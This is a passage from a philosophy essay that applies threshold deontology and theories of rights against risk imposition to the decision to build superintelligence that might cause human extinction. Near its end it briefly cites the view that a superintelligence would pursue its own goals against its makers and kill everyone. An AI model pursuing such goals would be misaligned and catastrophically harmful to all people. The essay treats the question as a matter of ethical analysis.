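# Threshold deontology and the risk of human extinction from AI: whether very large benefits could justify the gamble

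## Threshold deontology and the question about AI

Threshold deontology is the view in moral philosophy that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, but become permissible once enough is at stake. The threshold is the amount of good at which such an act becomes permissible.

Philosophers developed threshold deontology with killing, torture and war in mind. Artificial intelligence is a new and rather extreme application. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at almost every intellectual task. Its advocates hope it would save or improve billions of lives, but many people, including some advocates, fear it could kill everyone. Under threshold deontology, the prohibition on killing gives way when enough is at stake. It is far from obvious that the prohibition covers a gamble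 of this kind, or that saving or improving billions of lives would be enough to override it.

### Constraints and the transplant case

The background is a dispute between two families of moral theory. Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends only on its results. Rawling's *Deontology* contrasts deontology with a simple version of this view, whose one basic principle is that we should always bring about the best state of affairs we can. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, judge a state of affairs by the happiness or welfare in it.

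The standard case against this principle concerns a surgeon. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), five patients are dying of organ failure, and the surgeon could save all five by killing a healthy patient and transplanting the organs. Suppose that nothing else of importance follows, so nobody finds out and nobody loses trust in hospitals. Because one person dies and five are saved, a simple consequentialist has to conclude that the surgeon must kill the patient, a conclusion almost everyone finds monstrous.

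Deontologists explain the reaction by appealing to constraints. A constraint is a moral prohibition on a kind of act that holds even when the act would do more good than harm. Deontology also includes special duties to one's family and permission to do less than the most good one could, but constraints are the part that bears on AI.

A constraint does more than count heavily against an act. A consequentialist can agree that killing is very bad in itself, beyond the death it causes. But such a consequentialist would aim to minimize killings and so, as Rawling points out, should kill one innocent person if that is the only way to stop others from killing several. The American philosopher Robert Nozick denied this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains his view with an example in which A may not kill B even if killing B is the only way to stop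 W from killing X, Y and Z.

Nozick's reason was that people lead separate lives. Someone who sits through an hour at the dentist puts up with discomfort now and benefits later. When the surgeon kills one patient to save five, one person loses everything and only other people benefit. The step from "these are separate people" to "nobody may sacrifice one for another" needs more argument than Nozick gave it. But the separateness of persons matters for AI, because most of the people whom AI might kill are also people whom it might help.

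Constraints do not forbid everything that leads to a death. Most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five workers onto a track where it will kill one, although the numbers are the same as in the surgeon's case. One common explanation is that the surgeon uses the patient's body as the means of saving the five, whereas diverting the trolley would save the five even if the other track were empty. Other philosophers appeal to what the agent intends, or to the difference between causing a death and redirecting an existing threat. Constraints forbid different acts under these different explanations, so it takes some work to determine whether they forbid a risky technology.

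### The hidden nuclear device

Constraints look attractive in the transplant case, but much less so when the stakes are higher. In one such case, a hidden nuclear device will go off unless a person, A, tortures an innocent person. Philosophers also discuss versions with the same structure in which A must kill someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes variants in which ten, a thousand or a million people would otherwise die. Many would consider deontology absurd if it required A to stand by however many people would die.

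Absolutists, who believe that some constraints have no threshold and so nobody may ever break them, accept the result. Immanuel Kant gave absolutism its motto in 1795, when he endorsed the saying *fiat iustitia, pereat mundus*, "do justice though the world perish". Another source of the view is Roman Catholic moral theology, which has held that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2011).

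The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who coined the word "consequentialism" in 1958 and thought the doctrine shallow, went further and refused to debate the matter. She did not want to argue with anyone who thought in advance that it was an open question whether to procure the judicial execution of an innocent man, because she took the thought to show a corrupt mind. Her audience still pressed her with the case of a government that must execute an innocent man or face a hydrogen bomb war. She replied that it would be strange to have much hope of averting a war by giving in to men who made such a demand. She also complained that the case assumes only two courses of action, when nobody can know in advance what the possibilities will be. The government might pretend to comply and arrange for the man to escape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats her refusal as a peculiar and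 impatient way of stating absolutism, which seems fair. But her complaint about the two courses is a good one even for those who are not absolutists, and it applies to AI, since besides building it or abstaining, people can build it more slowly or more carefully.

The threshold view is the main alternative for a deontologist. Michael Moore, a philosopher of law who co-wrote the encyclopedia's entry on deontology, defended it in 1997. On this view, deontological norms hold despite bad consequences until those consequences become dire enough to cross a threshold, beyond which consequentialism applies. If the threshold lies somewhere between two and a thousand lives, for example, A may not torture B to save two people but may do so to save a thousand.

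Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is one of the firmest modern defences of individual rights, but in a footnote he left open whether constraints are absolute or whether people may break them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

Rawling restates the disagreement in terms of how strong a person's reasons are, which makes it easier to compare the positions. For an absolutist, the reason not to kill an innocent person is infinitely strong. For a threshold deontologist it is finite, but stronger than the badness of the killing would make it on its own. For a consequentialist, the strength of the reason just is a matter of how much good or bad would result. As an illustration, suppose that killing one person would save *n* others and that nothing else matters. Then:

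- a consequentialist permits the killing when *n* is greater than 1;
- a threshold deontologist permits it when *n* is greater than some number *k*, which is itself well above 1;
- an absolutist permits it for no value of *n*.

If *k* is 1,000, it is wrong for the surgeon to kill to save five, but not wrong for someone to kill to save a million. The view gives no reason to choose 1,000, and critics doubt that anyone could justify one figure over another. Defenders usually have in mind a threshold so high that in everyday life they and the absolutists condemn the same acts, which may be why most of the discussion has stayed with thought experiments. The stakes that people attribute to AI are unusual because they might exceed even a very high threshold. On some versions of the view, as Rawling notes, an agent may then be required to kill, not just permitted to.

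A few philosophers have tried to avoid both answers. Bernard Williams suggested that such situations lie beyond morality, and that we just act in them. Others would call the torture wrong and praise A for doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these moves as evasions. Williams's suggestion is somewhat plausible for a person with a bomb ticking in the next room, but much less so for AI, because companies and governments plan it over years and have plenty of time to ask whether they ought to go ahead.

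### Infringing, violating, waiving and overriding

To infringe a constraint, or the right that corresponds to it, is to act against it, whether permissibly or not. To violate it is to infringe it impermissibly. Ordinary language doesn't separate the two, which causes a good deal of confusion. Many philosophers write loosely that A "violates" the duty not to torture. On the stricter usage, A infringes the duty, and absolutists and threshold deontologists disagree about whether A also violates it.

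A right can stop ruling out an act in two ways. First, its holder can waive it by consenting. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Nozick, you have a right not to be struck on the nose, but you waive it when you agree to a boxing match, so an opponent who punches you does not infringe it. Second, someone else can override the right, which means infringing it without the holder's consent because enough is at stake. If A tortures B to save a million people, B has not consented. On one common view of outweighed duties, A would still owe B something afterwards, such as an apology or compensation.

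Debts of that kind are hard to make sense of when the harm is everyone's death, since nobody would be left to give or receive what is owed. Nozick allowed some acts that cross another person's boundaries without consent, provided the agent compensates the person fully. Where compensation is impossible, as when the act kills the person, he thought the agent must have consent. A developer of superintelligence therefore could not appeal to Nozick's allowance for compensation in the case where everyone dies.

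### The choice about AI

The actors in this case are the people who decide whether, when and how to build superintelligence. They include executives and researchers at a few companies, and the governments that could regulate or stop them. Haggstrom writes in *Full speed ahead* that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has more influence than almost anyone else on the race towards superintelligence.

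Everyone alive bears the risk, including the decision-makers. Very few of the others have had any say. Future generations may also count among those at risk, depending on one's view of people who do not yet exist.

AI could bring cures for diseases, longer lives and greater wealth. The most ambitious account, in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, which makes the gain comparable to saving everyone now alive. But AI could also kill every human, ending whatever future humanity would have had. The danger seems real enough to Haggstrom, who is 58, that he wonders whether AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

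Bostrom finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting, while Haggstrom finds the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's models use a person-affecting view, on which only effects on people who exist, or will exist whatever we do, matter morally. A reply defending *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong states that this view may be only one component of a more plausible and more complex one.

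Bostrom's models compare expected gains with expected losses. A threshold deontologist could accept every number in them and still not know what to do. If a constraint applies, the gains must exceed the losses by whatever margin the threshold requires. If no constraint applies, or if those at risk have waived their rights, the threshold is irrelevant and a comparison of this general kind may be enough.

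The choice also differs from the nuclear-device case in ways that could push the answer in either direction:

- A is certain to harm B, whereas a developer only exposes people to a chance of death. This seems to make the developer's act less serious, although the number of people exposed is as large as it could be.
- B gets nothing out of the torture. Many of the people at risk from AI stand to gain from it, which weakens the complaint that someone is sacrificing them for others. It does not amount to their consent.
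- A is averting a disaster. Some of the gains from AI would also avert deaths, but others would make tolerable lives better. Moore's statement of the threshold view concerns dire consequences, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise gives avoiding catastrophe as the main occasion for overriding a constraint. It is an open question whether improvements count towards a threshold at all.

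The comparison with surgery counts strongly against the last of these differences. Building superintelligence looks like a rescue if we think of ordinary death from disease and old age as a catastrophe already under way, but more like risking people's lives to give them something extra if we think of such death as a normal part of human life.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Arguments about AI and extinction often slide between three questions which need separate answers.

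*Do the benefits of AI override a constraint against risking everyone's death?* This question is about the people who would build superintelligence. Anyone who answers yes must assume that such a constraint exists, that the people at risk have not waived their rights, and that the benefits, discounted for the chance that they never arrive, reach the threshold. Someone who denies that the constraint exists might also let the developers go ahead, but would not think that the benefits had overridden anything.

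*Is extinction a loss that no benefit can outweigh?* This question is about how bad an outcome is, and people who don't believe in constraints can ask it too. A consequentialist who places enormous value on future generations might answer yes and oppose the gamble for that reason alone. A threshold deontologist might accept that a large enough benefit could outweigh extinction in principle, but still oppose the gamble because the actual benefits fall short of the threshold.

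*Does the danger of extinction permit breaking other constraints to prevent it?* This question is about whether people trying to stop superintelligence may use means such as lying, sabotage or violence against those building it. This is much closer to the original nuclear-device case, since someone would be harming particular people to avert a disaster.

Kant's motto, that justice should be done even if the world perishes, applies differently to building superintelligence and to stopping someone else from building it. An absolutist who thinks it wrong to expose everyone to a risk of death will refuse to build it, which forgoes the benefits but helps keep the world from perishing. Faced with someone else's dangerous project, the same absolutist may have to refuse the only act that would stop it, even if the world perishes as a result. For a threshold deontologist, if billions of lives are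 enough to override a constraint on the developer, it is hard to see why they should not also be enough to override one on a saboteur. Anyone who sets the threshold low to permit the gamble therefore has to consider what else it would permit.

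## Where a threshold lies and what happens when it is crossed

How much a low threshold would permit depends on what kind of threshold it is. It could be the same amount of good for every constraint, a larger amount for more serious wrongs, or some multiple of the harm that the agent does. These thresholds give similar answers in the cases philosophers usually discuss, where one person dies and many live, but different answers when the harm could fall on everyone alive, as it could with AI.

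### Fixed, sliding and multiplier thresholds

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel suggested that deliberately killing an innocent person is impermissible unless it is the only way to prevent some very large evil, such as the deaths of fifty innocent people. Cook (2017) defends the threshold view in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* and takes Nagel's suggestion to imply a ratio of roughly 50 to 1. Nagel gave no argument for choosing fifty rather than forty, but any figure will do for comparing the rules.

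Let *b* be the harm that the agent prevents and *h* the harm that the agent does, both measured in deaths. Then an act that infringes a constraint is permissible only if:

- *b* ≥ *T*, on a fixed threshold, where *T* is the same for every constraint;
- *b* ≥ *T*(*s*), on a sliding threshold, where *s* is the seriousness of the wrong and *T* rises with it;
- *b* ≥ *m* × *h*, on the multiplier rule, where *m* is how many times more a harm one inflicts weighs than an equal harm one fails to prevent.

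Suppose that *T* and *m* are both 50, and that the sliding threshold for killing one person is also 50. Suppose too that torture is as serious a wrong as killing, but that surviving it is only a fifth as bad for the victim as dying. Hearing a lie is a fiftieth as bad as dying, which is a great exaggeration but keeps the numbers whole. If killing twenty people is twenty times as serious as killing one, the agent must save at least this many lives:

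| Act | Fixed | Sliding | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to one person | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Torturing one person, who survives | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Killing one person | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Killing twenty people | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If a bomb is about to kill thirty people, the fixed threshold forbids even lying to stop it. The sliding threshold permits lying but not torture, and the multiplier rule permits both. If the bomb would kill 600, only the fixed threshold permits killing twenty people to stop it.

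The fixed threshold does badly here. It rules out a lie that would save forty-nine lives, and if consequentialism takes over once the threshold is reached, it permits killing forty-nine people to save fifty. A defender could instead require the net good, *b* − *h*, to be at least *T*. Killing forty-nine people would then be permitted only if it saved at least ninety-nine, which is better but still a weak constraint, and the lie would still be ruled out.

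Most defenders therefore prefer a sliding threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with stepping on a snail, which has a lower threshold than stepping on a baby. The multiplier rule is the special case in which the seriousness of a wrong depends only on how much harm it does. The rule is easy to calculate with, but the torture row shows its drawback, since many people think that some wrongs are worse than the harm they cause. Zamir and Medina wanted this sort of precision for legal policy, so in *Law, Economics, and Morality* they proposed using mathematical threshold functions to decide whether an act or rule may infringe a constraint. These functions make a person's assumptions explicit but don't determine which numbers to use.

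The form of the threshold matters greatly when *h* is everyone's death. Under a fixed threshold, killing about eight billion people requires no larger a benefit than killing one, except that there must still be a net gain. Under the multiplier rule with *m* at 50, someone certain to kill everyone would have to save 400 billion people. A developer of superintelligence would only be risking everyone's death, so the required number could be far lower.

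Two accounts of thresholds for rights restrict what can count towards the total at stake. Samantha Brennan's has three requirements. First, the total must reach a certain amount before anyone may infringe a given right, and that amount is much higher for killing people than for punching them on the nose. Second, each person whose interests count towards the total must have at least some minimum at stake. Third, at least one of them must stand to lose as much as the person whose right is infringed. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Judith Jarvis Thomson also restricts what can count. Cook points out that neither account specifies where the threshold for killing lies.

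A threshold might also depend on who is acting. Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett used the film *Death in Brunswick* to illustrate the moral dangers of friendship. In the film, a cook named Carl accidentally kills a kitchen hand who lunges at him. Carl's friend Dave hides the body in a stranger's coffin and later deceives the dead man's widow and son. Some people think that Dave ought to help Carl but that a stranger ought not to. A threshold deontologist can explain this by saying that what counts as a moral catastrophe varies with the agent's relationships. Dave knows Carl's character firsthand and can reasonably judge that he does not deserve prison, whereas a stranger knows only about the killing. The explanation doesn't extend to a politician who gives his unqualified children government jobs, because he cannot reasonably think it would be a catastrophe if they didn't get them.

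Dave's case does not seem to show that a developer with a dying parent has a lower threshold for building AI than the rest of us. Friendship lowers Dave's threshold by giving him knowledge that strangers lack, but nobody needs to know a cancer patient personally to see that the patient does not deserve to die.

### Whether any location would be arbitrary

Anthony Ellis thinks that the threshold view fails because nobody could justify putting the threshold in one place rather than another. In *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, his 1992 attack on the view, terrorists threaten to kill their hostages unless you murder someone. Act 1 is murdering one person to save one, Act 2 is murdering one to save two, and so on up to Act 400. A threshold deontologist thinks that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is not, and so seems to accept four claims:

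1. There is some number at which the act stops being wrong.
2. Nobody can specify that number in a way that isn't arbitrary.
3. The number marks the difference between right and wrong.
4. The difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

These claims are inconsistent, so the threshold deontologist has to give one up.

Ellis argues that the obvious move, rejecting the second claim, fails because the two considerations are incommensurable, meaning they have no common scale. For a deontologist, the wrongness of murder does not come from its consequences, while the reason to save the hostages is entirely about consequences, so we don't know what to compare. He contrasts this with breaking the speed limit to get someone with a heart attack to hospital. We can't say exactly how urgent the journey must be, but we know what to compare, because the speed limit and the driver's reason for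 breaking it both concern protecting people from death and injury.

Ellis considers the reply that a wise person would use judgement. He calls this a bluff, since judgement requires considerations to weigh, and the original question was how to weigh them. He also considers whether the threshold might lie at a particular act, such as Act 27, for a reason unknown to us. People who believe that a fetus becomes a person at a precise moment can at least describe what they don't know, but it is hard to think of anything more we could learn about the harm in Act 27 that would bear on whether the threshold lies there.

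The legal philosopher Larry Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) is a much-cited attack on Moore's version of threshold deontology. Even if almost everyone's intuition favoured a threshold of 56, Alexander would want a deeper explanation of why that intuition should settle where the threshold lies.

In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Moore answers critics by arguing that the most stringent obligation prevails in every case. The obligation not to kill is more stringent than the obligation to save lives when few lives are at stake, but less stringent when enough are. Moore says critics wrongly assume that, for threshold deontologists, consequences are irrelevant below the threshold and then inexplicably start to matter. His account partly answers the complaint that thresholds are an ad hoc addition to deontology, because the same principle applies throughout. But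 Ellis's question then becomes how to measure stringency. If we can only tell which obligation is more stringent by asking which one prevails, we can't use stringency to locate the threshold. Moore accepts that a defender must explain stringency without this circularity.

Cook rejects the first of the four claims, at least if it means that a single number separates the wrong acts from the required ones. He suggests that a threshold is a range. If it runs from Act 50 to Act 100, the murder is wrong below the range, optional within it and required above it. He uses people's considered judgements to locate the range. It begins roughly where people become unsure what to do and ends where they become sure again. He thinks the threshold deontologist is only trying to systematize common sense, and does not need to give a deeper explanation of why common sense is as it is.

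The word "heap" is vague in a similar way. Nobody can say how many grains make a heap, but three grains don't and a million do. Vagueness alone is no worse a problem for thresholds than for heaps. Cook's version has a further problem, because his range has two edges and he has to say where they lie. He places them wherever the group, on average, is comfortable putting them. He also accepts that different cultures may have different thresholds, none closer to the truth than another.

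That is awkward for AI, which puts every culture at risk at once, so someone would have to decide whose threshold applied. Few people have settled intuitions about billions of lives, either. Vagueness excuses us from finding an exact boundary, but it doesn't explain why the threshold for killing should be around fifty lives rather than fifty thousand, which I take to be the harder part of Ellis's challenge. The difference hardly matters in a bomb case with a million lives at stake, but it could matter a lot for AI, where the answer may depend on whether killing weighs ten times as much as failing to save or ten thousand times.

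### One life short of the threshold

Alexander also argues that thresholds have bizarre results wherever we put them. Suppose that the police may torture an innocent person only if at least 100 lives are at stake. A terrorist has hidden 99 hostages near a bomb, and he will reveal where they are only if the police torture his innocent mother. The police may not do so, because too few lives are at stake. But they know roughly where the bomb is, and a man in a wheelchair is close enough to be at risk of injury, though not death. If they trick him into moving closer, the bomb will kill him too unless they find it. With 100 lives now at stake, the police may torture the mother, and when they do, everyone near the bomb survives. The man in the wheelchair may even be better off, since he is no longer at risk of injury.

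Asking him to move would not help. Alexander thinks, and Cook agrees, that people cannot make torture permissible by volunteering to be in danger. So the police could apparently make it permissible only by deceiving him.

Cook replies that luring the man is itself wrong because it uses him as a means of making the torture permissible. Saving 100 lives is only just enough to justify the torture, so it cannot also justify the luring. If a million lives were at stake, the police might be permitted to do both. This seems right as far as it goes, since an agent who needs to infringe two constraints should have to justify infringing both together.

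The reply also applies to AI companies, which sometimes argue that they must build powerful systems because less careful rivals are about to. A company that helped to create that race would be in something like the position of the police. It could not simply count the resulting danger as a reason to build, but would also have to justify its part in creating that danger.

But the result is still somewhat odd when nobody lures the man into range. Suppose he takes a wrong turn and wheels himself there. There are now 100 lives at stake, so the police may torture the mother, and the ninety-nine hostages are saved only because a stranger got lost. Any sharp threshold has results of this kind. A vague threshold makes them less stark, since one extra life would never turn a clearly wrong act into a clearly permissible one.

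In another of Alexander's cases, a terrorist holds 100 hostages in separate places, each with a bomb. That is enough lives to meet the threshold, so the police begin to torture the terrorist's mother. The terrorist then reveals where one hostage is. Only ninety-nine remain in danger, which is below the threshold, so the police must apparently stop, having tortured someone to save one life. Alexander objects that the other hostages served only to bring the number up to the threshold so that one person could be saved.

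According to Cook, the police should continue, because the whole process saves 100 people and that justifies the torture from start to finish. He accepts that if the terrorist stopped talking after fifty, the torture would never have been permissible. Whether the police acted permissibly then depends on something they could not have known when they began. It would be more sensible to ask what they could reasonably expect, but they would have to ask this again after each hostage, which raises the same puzzle again.

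The same choice arises for a technology that people build in stages. Suppose early AI systems have already produced most of the medical benefits, and the next system would add a little more at a further risk to everyone. The existing cures help to justify the next system if we judge the project as a whole, but not if we judge each step separately, because we would keep them even if we stopped. For that reason, judging each step separately looks much better to me in this case. Cook could perhaps agree, and say that the torture is one continuous act while building several AI systems is not.

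In Alexander's remaining case, the police torture both the terrorist's brother and his sister to save 100 people, because they are unsure whether torturing one sibling will be enough. If either would have been enough, one of the tortures was permissible and the other was not, and Alexander asks which sibling the police wronged. Cook avoids the question by treating the wrong as impersonal, so that the police broke a constraint but did not wrong either sibling in particular. The drawback is that deontology is attractive partly because it explains why victims in particular have standing to complain, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. It might be better to say that the police wronged both siblings by adopting a plan that required saving more than 100 lives to justify it.

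### Reasoning past the threshold

Once the threshold is crossed, the agent still has to decide what to do. Suppose a million people are in danger, far above any plausible threshold. The agent can kill one person and save 999,980 of them, or kill ten and save them all. If consequentialism applies above the threshold, the agent should kill ten, because nine more killings save twenty more people. If killings still count fifty times as much as deaths the agent fails to prevent, the nine extra killings count as much as 450 such deaths, so the agent should kill only one.

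Alexander objects that the straightforward consequentialist answer treats people as expendable resources once the threshold is reached. The weighted answer avoids this, at least in part, because every further victim needs a further justification. Suppose the benefits of superintelligence were large enough to override the constraint. On the consequentialist answer, an AI developer could then drop any safety precaution whose expected benefit was slightly smaller than what would be lost through the delay. On the weighted answer, the lives at risk would keep their extra weight in each such decision, so the developer would need a much better reason to drop the precaution.

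A different objection to the weighted answer is that a threshold deontologist is really a consequentialist who has adjusted the numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing a 1982 article by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, suggests that a sliding threshold may be extensionally equivalent to a consequentialism that gives extra weight to the agent's own acts, meaning that the two would give the same verdict in every case. The multiplier rule requires that *b* ≥ *m* × *h*, which is the same as requiring that *b* − (*m* × *h*) is not negative. A consequentialist who counted each death they caused as *m* deaths would use exactly that test. The equivalence also holds for other sliding thresholds if the weight varies with the seriousness of the wrong.

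This would be an odd consequentialist, though, because the value of an outcome would depend on who does the killing. In Nozick's example, A could kill B to stop W from killing X, Y and Z. With *m* at 50, A counts B's death as fifty deaths and the other three as one each, and so refuses. W, deciding whether to kill the three, has to count their deaths as 150. A and W therefore rank the same outcomes differently. Most consequentialists think an outcome has the same value for everyone, and they base their objection to constraints on that. One could as easily describe the weighted view as deontology in consequentialist notation.

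Saul Smilansky similarly objects that a view on which consequences sometimes override constraints is a form of pluralism and shouldn't be called deontology. Cook answers that constraints come first because the thresholds are so high, and he concedes that weights of 70 to 30 or 80 to 20 might not deserve the name. I doubt the label matters much. Sen's equivalence is useful for thinking about AI because a threshold deontologist can use the same estimates of benefit and harm as a consequentialist and disagree only about *m*. But two theories that permit the same acts can still differ about what an agent owes to the people harmed.

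### What the agent still owes

Christa Johnson (2019) argues in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* that a constraint continues to bind even when it is permissible to infringe it. Johnson compares two people who each save a net 10,000 lives. Claudia, a rich entrepreneur, gives a million dollars to a very efficient charity. Janik kills an innocent bystander to retrieve a detonator that someone has put inside the bystander's body, which is the only way to stop a bomb that would kill 10,001 people. Even if both are morally required to act, we think well of Claudia if she is delighted and proud, but we wonder what is wrong with Janik if he feels the same way.

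Johnson thinks that Janik should feel "tragic-remorse", a term she takes from Stephen de Wijze. Regret is too weak, since an onlooker could feel it, and ordinary remorse implies that Janik should have done something else. Tragic-remorse combines guilt, shame, pride and anguish, and often calls for reparations. De Wijze holds that someone in Janik's position does wrong in order to do right. Johnson denies that the act is wrong, but says that it compromises a person's dignity and so leaves a moral residue. She replies to Alexander that Janik does not treat the bystander as an expendable resource, because he still respects the bystander through what he feels and does about the killing.

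Johnson also offers a reason for having thresholds. Respect for people means not killing them, but also giving weight to those our choices will affect. An absolutist in Janik's place could claim to have considered the 10,001. Johnson finds this insincere, since no number of people could have changed the decision. The absolutist might answer that a judge can listen seriously to a plea that the law does not allow her to grant. But if Johnson is right, the threshold comes from the same respect for persons as the constraint against killing, and Ellis is wrong to assume that the two sides have nothing in common. This still doesn't settle where the threshold lies, and Johnson doubts that any foundational theory will. She would settle it by reflective equilibrium, adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together.

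Johnson's examples all have survivors. If superintelligence killed everyone, remorse, mourning and compensation would all be impossible. But she also says that agents should feel the weight of what they are doing while they deliberate, and a developer could still do that. A developer could also try to make amends in advance, for instance by sharing the early gains from AI widely. Making amends afterwards would be possible only if some people survived, and would be easiest if the gamble succeeded and the developer owed them only for having put them at risk.

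On Johnson's account, this does not make the gamble impermissible, because an agent who fails to feel tragic-remorse is open to criticism but may still have done the right thing. It does weaken her reply to Alexander, because much of her evidence that the victim still counts is what the agent does after the killing. One could respond by setting a higher threshold for acts that might leave nobody to make amends to. Johnson doesn't propose this, but it would fit her view that respect for the victim must continue after the threshold is reached.

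## Whether exposing everyone to a risk of death breaks a constraint

A threshold matters only if there is a constraint to override. A developer of superintelligence hopes that nobody will die, but might still infringe a constraint against killing, against using people as means, or against imposing serious risks. Which constraint applies matters because each could have a different threshold.

### Killing people and using them as means

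The constraint against using people as means applies poorly to building AI, because a developer's plans don't depend on anyone's death and would fail if an AI killed everyone. The surgeon, by contrast, needs the patient's organs, and the police in Alexander's cases need the mother to suffer. A company that releases a system partly to learn how it misbehaves is arguably using the public as test subjects, but that is an objection to one way of testing AI, not to building it.

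The doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic moral theology, gives this difference moral weight. It allows an agent to cause a harm that it would be wrong to intend, provided that the harm is neither the agent's aim nor a means to it, and that the good effect is important enough to justify the harm. The usual example is a pilot who bombs a weapons factory knowing that the explosion will kill people living nearby. Their deaths do nothing to help the pilot, whereas a pilot who bombs civilians to frighten their government into surrender needs them to die. Deaths from superintelligence would be like those near the factory, so the developer meets the condition about intention but still has to show that the benefits are important enough.

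Philippa Foot, who introduced the trolley problem in 1967, doubted that intention was the whole explanation. She imagined a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas, but doing so would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. The sixth patient's death would be only a side effect, but Foot thought the hospital must not make the gas, because it would be killing the sixth patient and only failing to save the five if it refrained. Building superintelligence looks similar, since the developer would be creating a new threat but did not cause the diseases that AI might cure. The fact that the AI would do the killing would do little to excuse the developer, since we blame someone who lets a tiger loose even though the tiger chooses whom to attack.

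A constraint against doing harm could therefore cover deaths that nobody intends. But if the chance of extinction is 10%, there is a 90% chance that the developer kills nobody, and we learn whether the act was a killing only when it is too late to prevent it. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) describes a similar problem. An engineer decides not to reinforce a bridge before a single heavy transport crosses it, despite a 50% chance of collapse, and the bridge holds. If only the actual outcome mattered, her decision would have been right, but hardly anyone believes it was.

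The constraint also cannot cover every death that an act leads to. A trip to the shops slightly delays other drivers, and the effects spread until, over the centuries, the trip has caused many deaths and prevented about as many. The multiplier rule would permit the trip only if it prevented *m* times as many deaths as it caused, so the trip would be wrong. Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The paralysis argument* that standard constraints on doing harm therefore imply, absurdly, that we should try to do as little as possible. The response they find most promising is to accept, in practice, a very demanding duty to do good with a focus on the long term. A less drastic response is to limit the constraint to dangers that the agent has some particular reason to expect. A shopper has no reason to expect more deaths from going out than from staying in, but AI developers do have reason to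 expect danger, and some have publicly warned of extinction.

### How slight a risk can be

A constraint on imposing risk can be applied without waiting for the outcome, because the developer imposes the risk whatever happens afterwards. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, introduces this kind of constraint with a case of Russian roulette. A puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at B, who is asleep, and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and B never finds out. A seems to have infringed B's rights even though B suffered no harm. No amount of enjoyment could justify the act, a bystander could have used force to prevent it, and the state could punish A for it.

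It is hard to say how large a risk must be before it infringes such a right. When A makes toast, there is a tiny chance of a fire that kills B next door. A right against every risk, if nobody may ever infringe it, would forbid A to make toast and forbid anyone to drive in a town where other people live. Hansson concludes that it would make human society impossible.

Nozick, who first raised the problem, thought that the natural-rights tradition could not solve it by saying that the right lapses below a certain probability of harm, because the tradition holds that stealing even "a penny or a pin" violates the owner's rights. If there is no minimum size of harm, it is hard to see why there should be a minimum probability. Hansson grants that a slight chance of a great harm is not the same as a slight harm, but he thinks that any limit would have to come from outside the theory of rights. This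 objection is much like Ellis's complaint about arbitrary thresholds, but it concerns whether there is a constraint in the first place.

Smith describes two further problems for a probability limit. If the limit is one in 500,000, A could choose at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of them loaded, and play Russian roulette on B without infringing any right, which seems wrong. The second problem, from the philosopher David McCarthy, is that a limit can permit a risk merely because it is spread over many people. If A dumps a toxic chemical in a pond shared with B, B has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. If A dumps it in a river, each of a million people downstream has a one-in-a-million chance, and it is more likely than not that somebody is harmed. A limit between one in a thousand and one in a million would forbid using the pond but allow using the river.

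Spreading a risk over many people matters less for extinction. The people downstream face separate risks, but if an AI will kill either everyone or no one, each person's chance of dying equals the chance of extinction. Hansson reports that the most common limits for lethal risks are one in 100,000 and one in a million, and that proposed limits above one in 10,000 are hard to find. A 10% chance of extinction exposes each person to a risk a thousand times higher than one in 10,000.

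McCarthy's own solution is to keep the right against every risk but deny that rights are absolute. If I suddenly fall ill and can survive only by taking a drug from your stockpile, I infringe your right to it but do not violate it. Similarly, A infringes B's right by making toast, but permissibly, because A's reasons sufficiently outweigh the burden on B. On this account a developer of superintelligence infringes about eight billion rights, and whether that is permissible depends on the reasons for building it. This fits threshold deontology, but the threshold must be very low in some cases if wanting toast is enough to meet it. Smith objects that rights lose significance if such a trivial reason can override them. Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) finds serious practical problems both with probability limits and with the view that every infringement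 creates a duty to compensate, which would presumably require A to compensate the neighbours each time A makes toast.

McCarthy also has to explain why roulette with 100,000 revolvers is so much worse than making toast. Following a suggestion of Judith Jarvis Thomson's, he argues that the difference is that the roulette player intends to impose a risk and A, who is making toast, does not. Smith replies with a case in which A's toaster is broken and someone offers A toast for playing low-risk roulette on B. A wants only the toast, but the act is hardly any better. Conversely, if A makes toast purely in the hope of endangering B, that is nasty, but B would be going too far by breaking A's fingers to stop it. If Smith is right, a developer's good intentions excuse the risk much less than the doctrine of double effect would suggest.

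Smith prefers to measure risk by how abnormal the harm would be. If B dies in the roulette game, the death needs no special explanation, because the bullet had to be in one of the chambers. If B dies because A made toast, we expect an explanation such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. On this view, B has a right against harms that would need little special explanation, however improbable they are. Some people think that a superintelligence would pursue its own goals unless its makers found a way to prevent it, which would make extinction one of the normal results of building it. Others think that extinction from AI would need a special explanation, such as a technical fault.

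### Fair systems and personal autonomy

Hansson starts with a right that others not expose us to risk, and asks when they may override it. He reaches an answer by correcting a series of rules. A may expose B to a risk only if:

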